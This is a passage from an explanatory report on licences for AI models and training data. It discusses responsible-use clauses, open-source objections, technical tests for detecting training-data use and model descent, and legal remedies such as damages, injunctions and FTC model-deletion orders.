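The list of forbidden uses is also vague in places. BLOOM's licence forbids uses that have "the effect" of discriminating against people, so a user could break it without knowing. It also bans medical advice even when a doctor checks the answers, whereas a version of the clause in McDuff and colleagues' list of common clauses allows medical uses with accreditation or professional oversight. Clearer clauses would help honest users, but each developer who improves the wording adds another licence for them to read. McDuff and colleagues want standard clauses that developers can choose from a menu.

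People used an online generator for responsible-use licences to write 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025. The most popular of its three types also limits the model to research. These developers seem to treat a list of forbidden uses as an addition to a research-only restriction, not a replacement.

Another objection is that a private developer should not decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Contractor and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it spreads the decision among the people who build AI systems. McDuff and colleagues add that legislation is slow, and that a developer may know about a weakness in a particular model that no general law would cover. Meta's military exceptions show that a developer can respond faster than a legislature, but also that it can change the rules to suit its own politics or business.

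Many of the uses these licences typically ban, such as fraud and harming children, are already illegal. Someone willing to break these laws is unlikely to obey a licence. The bans could make more difference to lawful uses, such as an insurer's automatic refusals in a country that allows them. But people also disagree most about whether developers should be able to restrict lawful uses.

Supporters can argue that a licence can be useful even if it doesn't stop criminals. Contractor and colleagues hoped that licences would establish norms among developers, and the overlap between lists of restricted uses suggests some agreement about what belongs on them. A licence also gives a developer a stated reason to cut off a customer. A public body could use the same list when buying AI, and would then have a direct contract with the supplier. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government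 centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licences do not allow unethical use. These benefits are plausible, particularly among companies that already check licences, but counts of licence labels can't show whether anyone behaved differently.

### The open-source dispute

Free-software advocates hold that anyone should be able to run a program for any purpose. A list of forbidden purposes contradicts this principle, however reasonable each entry is. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, defined open-source AI partly in response to the spread of these lists, and its definition keeps the freedom to use a system for any purpose. According to the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, the OSI does not recognise the Llama 4 licence as open.

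The dispute has practical consequences. The GPL, a common open-source licence, does not let people add restrictions, so a developer who builds on GPL code may be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL licence. An international standard for digital public goods requires OSI-approved licences for software, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which calls licensing the most contested part of applying the standard to models. According to an early assessment published by Sonar, RAIL was not open source but might still become the most important licence of the next three to five years.

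Several leading developers have since chosen permissive licences. DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions and its later R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. By May 2025, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi also had no use restrictions, while Llama and Google's Gemma still had them. Stable Diffusion went from a responsible-use licence to an open-source one and back again. McDuff and colleagues think these changes reflect developers' uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

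The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a training dataset, under a licence that listed forbidden uses. It later replaced that licence with a permissive one, which allowed it to release OLMo, the model it had trained on Dolma, under Apache-2.0.

Users can also avoid a licence's use restrictions by choosing a more permissively licensed model. A military laboratory that wanted to build another ChatBIT could do so without breaking Meta's terms by starting from DeepSeek R1, whose licence does not forbid military use.

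## How is a breach found, and what can be done about it?

Suppose the leaf laboratory finds an app that names plant diseases and suspects the company trained it on the laboratory's photographs. The laboratory can show the app leaves and read its answers, but it can't see the model's weights or training data. Researchers have developed several tests for such cases, but most need more access than this, and a positive result is often weaker evidence than it looks.

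### Testing for one record

Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data. A language model gives each word of a text a probability, and it tends to give higher probabilities to texts it trained on. The simplest test averages these probabilities and counts the text as training data if the average is high enough. The tester needs the probabilities, so the test doesn't work on a service that returns only answers.

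A lower threshold flags more of the texts a model was trained on (members), but also wrongly flags more texts it was not trained on (non-members). *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared existing tests at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of non-members. The tests caught about 14 to 18 per cent of members, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

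A court could infer very little from such a result. Suppose the other evidence gives a 30 per cent chance that a company trained on a certain article, and the best of these tests then comes back positive. The chance rises to about 43 per cent (0.3 × 0.175 ÷ (0.3 × 0.175 + 0.7 × 0.10)), which is still short of "more likely than not", the usual standard in an American civil case.

The choice of texts to compare can also make tests look better than they are. If the members are news articles from 2022 and the non-members are from 2024, a program can separate them by looking for mentions of 2024 events, without using the model. *SoK* (2024), a review by researchers at Imperial College London and Sense Street, checked six datasets that others had used to evaluate membership tests. A program that only counted words found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. *Blind Baselines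 Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) concluded that such evaluations "cannot be trusted".

In the 2026 comparison, a word-counting program did no better than chance, so the tests' low scores there are probably a fairer guide to what they can do.

Stronger tests train extra models, called reference models, to learn how a model's response to a text depends on whether it was trained on that text. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that one such test, LiRA, easily beats guessing on pre-trained language models. But training the reference models takes so much computing power that few universities could afford it for a single dispute.

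### Testing for a whole dataset

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many records. Suppose the laboratory had kept back 1,000 photographs, chosen at random, when it published the rest. It runs a membership test on those and on 1,000 published ones. If the test had the error rates of the best one above, it would pick out about 175 published photographs and 100 unpublished ones. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap of 75, so the laboratory would have good evidence that the company used its collection, even though it could not be sure about any single picture. (Those error rates come from language models, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

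The method depends on the unpublished records being just like the published ones. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that data owners seldom set any aside. Even a randomly withheld set of one author's blog posts differed enough from the rest to interfere with the method. The paper proposes generating artificial text to stand in for the missing records.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) later tested that substitute on small collections. It gave the right answer in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than one would expect from tossing a coin, and missed nearly all the collections that the model had trained on. A court should therefore not treat a negative result as proof that a company is innocent.

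Some newer versions examine only the model's answers. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) trains the suspect model further on part of the collection and measures how its answers change. It reports high detection rates at a 5 per cent false positive rate. But the tester must fine-tune the suspect model, which an app does not allow, and still needs records that the model has never seen.

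*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also needs only a model's answers, but it is unreliable if the developer used less than half of the collection. A company that took 10,000 of the 50,000 leaf photographs might escape detection.

### Planting a marker

A provider can prepare for a dispute by putting something in the data that nobody else would have a reason to invent. The laboratory could label a few photographs with a made-up disease, "Marlow's blight". If the company's app ever gave that answer, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence, and the laboratory could find this out just by using the app.

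For text, the provider can generate 1,000 random sentences, publish one and keep the other 999 secret. It then checks whether the suspect model gives the published sentence the highest probability of the 1,000. A model that wasn't trained on that sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The provider knows this false-positive rate exactly because it chose the sentence at random. It can't calculate the chance of missing a real case, which depends on how often the sentence appears in the data and whether the developer removes repeated text.

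A false label added to research data as a marker is an error that honest users will also train on. If the laboratory warns them about it, dishonest users will learn what to remove. A faint pattern in the pictures would do less damage, but resizing the files might destroy it.

A marker shows that the data reached the model. If each recipient gets a different marker, it can also show who passed the data on.

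### Testing where a model came from

A publisher of weights can check whether someone else's model descends from its own by comparing the two models' weights, if it can get the other model's. This works because a fine-tuned model usually keeps most of the numbers it started with. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the harder case, in which the publisher can send questions to the suspect model but can't get its weights.

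*Stemma* (2026) looks for fine details of behaviour that related models tend to share and independently trained models usually don't. It reports separating the two groups better than earlier tests. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to possible next words, and works even when a service reveals probabilities for only the most likely words. For each of several models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, it narrowed the possible parents to a small group of related models, but had difficulty telling the parent from its close relatives.

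This limitation could decide a case. Suppose a publisher releases one version of a model for research only and a similar version for any use. A test that identifies only the model family can't show which version a company started from, and commercial use would be a breach only if it started from the research-only version.

### Lawsuits, tips and slips

People often reveal breaches that technical tests can't. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents. In the suits against OpenAI, for example, the plaintiffs have investigated why it deleted two collections of books in 2022. A magistrate judge held that OpenAI had given up the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, partly because the claim of wilful infringement put its state of mind at issue (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Deletion Is Not Infringement* (2025) criticises the ruling). But a provider needs some evidence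 to start a lawsuit, so demanding documents helps most when the provider already has a good idea of what happened.

Insiders and journalists can supply that first piece of evidence. UK Biobank learned of the listings on Xianyu from an anonymous researcher. An employee who knows what a company trained on could also report it, at some risk to their job. The training-data summaries that the EU requires don't put an employee at risk, but they are much less specific than an insider's report could be.

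A company's own software can also reveal which model it built on. In March 2026, Cursor, an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer intercepted messages from Cursor's software and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor admitted the connection within hours, and a co-founder called leaving it out of the announcement a mistake. Cursor also quickly blocked this kind of interception, so a developer who looked a little later might have found nothing.

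Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5", according to the text quoted on Hacker News. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold.

Moonshot did not complain. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". If the partnership came with its own licence, Cursor may never have had to display the name. The statement did not mention attribution, so the episode is poor evidence of a breach, although it is good evidence of where Composer 2 came from.

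The model's Chinese origin also caused Cursor trouble. In November 2026, two US House committees reported that Cursor planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

### Suspension and takedown

The mildest remedy is to stop supplying whoever broke the terms, as UK Biobank did when it banned the hospitals. A provider can do this within minutes and without a court, but it hurts only those who want something more from the provider.

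A provider that can claim copyright in the material can also send takedown notices to websites that host copies, as Meta did over LLaMA.

If neither is enough, the provider has to go to court, and what it can ask for depends partly on how it worded the restriction.

### A condition or a promise

Compare two ways of writing the laboratory's terms:

1. You may copy these photographs, *provided that* you use them only for research.
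2. You may copy these photographs. You agree to use them only for research.

The wording of a research-only license affects what a laboratory can do about a breach, even where most readers would see no difference. If research use is a condition of the permission, a company that copies the laboratory's photographs for a product has no permission and may infringe copyright. The license may instead permit the copying and add a separate promise, which lawyers call a covenant, to use the photographs only for research. If the company breaks that promise, the laboratory can generally sue only for breach of contract.

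The leading American case on this is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that gave away software for programming the chips in model trains. The software's licence let anyone copy and change the files provided that they marked their changes and met one of several other requirements. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included parts of these files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of the changes.

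Jacobsen asked for an order to stop this while the case continued. The trial judge refused, reasoning that the licence was so broad that Katzer could at most have broken a contract. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because the licence said it set out "conditions" and used the words "provided that", which usually create a condition under California law. The court also rejected the idea that Jacobsen had nothing to lose because his software was free. Free software can bring its authors a reputation and improvements from strangers, and the notices led those strangers back to the project. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to reconsider whether to grant the order.

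This reasoning fits research-only restrictions well, because providers who don't charge researchers also expect something in return, such as citations, corrections or a chance to sell commercial licences.

Moonshot's attribution clause is less clear. In the version for the earlier Kimi K2, Moonshot AI (2025) added it after the standard licence text, at the end of the paragraph that disclaims liability. Moonshot wrote that large companies "shall prominently display" the name, but did not use "provided that". A court might still read the clause as a condition, but a company could argue that it is only a promise.

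If a user doesn't need permission, for example because the training is fair use, only a promise can bind them. A careful provider would therefore write the restriction as both a license condition and a promise, and require users to accept it before they download anything.

### Damages and injunctions

Contract damages are meant to put the provider where it would have been if the user had kept the promise. If the provider gave the dataset away, damages may be close to nothing. But if it normally sells commercial licences for $10,000, it has a reasonable claim to about that much, even if the user's app earned millions. A contract can fix the damages in advance, but American courts generally won't enforce a sum so high that it amounts to a punishment. These small sums may be another reason universities so rarely sue over transfer agreements.

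Without a contract, a provider might argue that the company has unjustly enriched itself. The court in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* held that federal copyright law overrides such a claim when it concerns the use of copyrighted works, as the copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) explains. The court did not decide whether copyright law also overrides a claim based on an actual promise not to train.

Infringement damages can be much larger. A US copyright owner can claim the infringer's profits or, if it registered the work in time, a sum for each work without proving any loss. The shadow library Anna's Archive copied 86 million audio files from Spotify and did not respond when Spotify and the record companies sued. The judge awarded them $322 million for copyright infringement, breach of contract and bypassing technical protections, according to Tech Newsday's *Anna’s Archive ordered to pay $322M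 over Spotify scraping case*. They will have more difficulty collecting the money, because the defendants ignored the lawsuit.

To get an early injunction (a court order to stop doing something), a plaintiff must show irreparable harm. Jacobsen wanted to sue for infringement partly because courts in California then presumed such harm from infringement but not from a broken contract. Even in 2008, the Federal Circuit noted that this presumption might not survive a recent Supreme Court decision.

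Plaintiffs have found it hard to get injunctions against AI companies. In March 2025 a judge in California refused to stop Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics while their lawsuit continued. She found that the proposed order was too broad and that it was not needed to prevent irreparable harm, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). A laboratory that asked only for one app to stop using one dataset would avoid the first objection but perhaps not the second, because harm is not irreparable if a licence fee would compensate for it.

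### Deleting the model

A company that has to delete its data can still use the model it trained, so the strongest remedy is to make it delete the model too.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, developed this remedy. The remedy's best-known early use was against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed using users' photos and videos.

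The settlement gave the company 90 days to delete the models. In January 2022 the company reported that it had done so, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). The FTC reached similar settlements with the education company Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the owners of the weight-loss app Kurbo.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces the remedy used against Everalbum to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had misused Facebook data. That order covered any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, and later orders use similar words. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. Under it, a company that had put the laboratory's 50,000 photographs into a training set of 5 billion would have to delete the whole model, even though the photographs made up only one picture in 100,000. He thinks courts should instead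 consider how culpable the company was, who would be hurt by deletion and whether a milder remedy would do.

He also found that no court had yet ruled on the remedy. The FTC had ordered it only in cases where it was at least plausibly proportionate, so nobody knows whether a judge would impose it on a company that contested it.

The FTC has since become less keen on deletion orders. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that they "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out (Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required neither deletion nor payment.

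In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, against its own privacy policy. The FTC began investigating after a newspaper article in 2019. Its settlement with OkCupid did not bind Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything. But in April 2026, nearly 12 years after receiving the photos, Clarifai certified that it had deleted them and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*).

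A university can't issue an order like the FTC's. It could write a duty to delete models into its contract, or ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies under US copyright law. Such a court order would cover a model only if the weights contain a copy of the university's work.

Settlements can also be limited to the data. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's settlement with authors requires it to destroy the pirated book files within 30 days of final approval.

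### Once the weights are public

An order to delete a model binds only the company that receives it. If that company has already published the weights, the order doesn't cover other people's copies, and nobody has a list of those copies. Anna's Archive released some of the Spotify files even after a judge had told it not to. According to The Next Web, nobody knows whether Clarifai's models remain in other companies' products, for example through licensing.

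Deleting a model still has some effect after it has been published. The company can no longer sell or improve it, and large customers may stop using a model that a court has ruled against. If someone publishes a derived model and also sells a product, the provider can bring a new case against them, and tests of whether one model was built from another could help identify the derived model. But each case would cost money, and people could still download more copies of the original.

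Deletion is therefore most useful for models that companies keep on their own servers, where a provider can seldom examine the weights, and least useful for open weights, which anyone can examine.

### Fifty recipients or 50,000 downloads

In this example, two providers offer the same dataset. One gives it to 50 institutions it has vetted, each of which signs a contract allowing inspections. The other posts it online with a research-only label, and people download it 50,000 times without giving their names. All rates and costs here are illustrative, including the assumption that 2 per cent of users in each group break the terms.

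The first provider inspects all 50 institutions. The second can't inspect people it doesn't know, so it tests 2,000 products that someone might have built with the data. Suppose 100 rule-breakers each used the data to build one of these products, and the other 900 used it inside their companies, where no outsider can look. The test flags 80 per cent of the products built with the data and 5 per cent of those built without it.

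| Illustrative figures | 50 vetted recipients | 50,000 anonymous downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Users who break the terms | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cost of checking | 50 inspections at $2,000 = $100,000 | 2,000 tests at $100 = $200,000 |
| Correct accusations | 1 | 80 |
| False accusations | 0 | 95 |
| Cost of investigating accusations | Included in the inspection | 175 at $5,000 = $875,000 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $1,075,000 |
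| Share of rule-breakers found | 100% | 8% |
| Likely legal claim | Breach of a signed contract | Copyright infringement, if the use needed permission |

The second provider pays less for each rule-breaker it finds, about $13,400 compared with $100,000, because it has so many to find. But it spends more than ten times as much in total, misses 920 of them and accuses more innocent companies than guilty ones. Even a much better test would miss the 900 rule-breakers who never released a product.

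The first provider's figures are too favorable, because an institution could hide misuse from an inspector and vetting 50 applicants also costs money. The provider has turned away everyone else, including many researchers who would have followed the rules.

The first provider's advantage lasts only while the data stays with the 50 institutions. If one of them posts the files online, the first provider faces the same search as the second. If it had put a different marker in each copy, it could identify which institution the files came from and could sue that institution for breach of contract.
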